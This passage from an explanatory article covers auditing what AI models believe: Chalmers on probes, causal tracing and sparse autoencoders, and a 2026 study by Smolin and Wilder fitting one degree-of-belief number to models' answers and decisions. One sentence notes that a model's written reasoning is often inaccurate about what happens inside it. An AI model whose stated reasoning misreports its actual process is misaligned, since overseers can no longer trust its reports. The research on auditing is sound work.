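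Chalmers explains that no existing method comes close to this. Causal tracing examines one fact at a time, and the representations it finds are sensitive to wording. Researchers usually have to train a probe for each claim, using examples whose truth they already know. Sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity into recognisable features, can reveal concepts nobody was looking for. One analysis of Claude 3 Sonnet used 34 million such features, of which only about 100 were active at a time. But an auditor who sees that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active cannot tell from this alone whether the model is representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

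A model's written reasoning is already in sentences, but it is often inaccurate about what happens inside the model and leaves much of it out. One promising approach combines several probes. In a small artificial setting, researchers used one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to match them, recovering claims such as "Greg lives in Italy".

Chalmers argues that the project of logging AI systems' beliefs doesn't depend on whether they have minds, since even a thermostat represents a temperature and has a goal in some sense. He is answering philosophers who would object that AI systems have no minds and therefore no beliefs to log. He thinks the lack of a complete theory of what makes an internal state represent one claim and not another is a more serious difficulty, and he expects the work to take decades.

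### One degree of belief behind many answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), the economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder take the opposite approach and look only at behaviour. If a model has a belief, its answers to differently framed questions should be consistent, so they test whether a single number, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, can predict many of its answers.

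Nine models each received 500 cases in each of three areas. They had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. Each model answered 16 separate prompts per case, three about how likely the claim was and 13 about decisions, such as whether to screen the patient or accept a bet.

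For yes-or-no decisions, Smolin and Wilder assumed a simple relationship between the degree of belief *z* and the probability of saying yes:

logit P(yes) = α + β · logit(*z*)

where logit(*p*) means log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Each type of decision has its own α and β, which stay the same for all cases, while *z* differs from case to case. Suppose α is 2.2 and β is 1 for the decision to screen a patient. The model is then equally likely to say yes or no when *z* is about 0.10, and it says yes about 79 percent of the time when *z* is 0.30. A larger β would make the switch from no to yes sharper.

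The researchers estimated α and β from one set of cases. For new cases, they inferred *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more complicated curves made no noticeable difference.

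The predictions for the strongest models also held in new areas and when decisions were framed differently. For example, for someone who cares only about the average result, screening whenever the disease is at least 33.3 percent likely is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins two points or loses one. The strongest models treated such decisions almost alike, while weaker ones were often more reluctant when the decision was framed as a bet.

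The most practical result for an auditor is that asking a model for a probability worked well. In the best models, this one answer had more than 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. An auditor would still need to check whether this holds for edited facts, which Smolin and Wilder did not study. An edited model might give a high probability for "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" but still book a hotel in Paris when asked for one near the tower.

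How strongly a model believes something also depends on what it has just written. The researchers had two models reason through each case five times, then sampled five probability estimates from the end of each attempt. About half of the variation within a case came from differences between attempts. Two copies of the same model can therefore have different degrees of belief about the same patient because they reasoned differently, and an audit that takes one answer per question can't show whether a belief is stable or depends on a particular line of reasoning.

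The test covers only single decisions about claims that are either true or false. The prompt also gave the details of each case, so the models had to work out most of these beliefs on the spot from the patient's age or what a player had said. It is not yet known whether a single degree of belief would predict a model's answers about a fact stored in its weights, before and after an edit.
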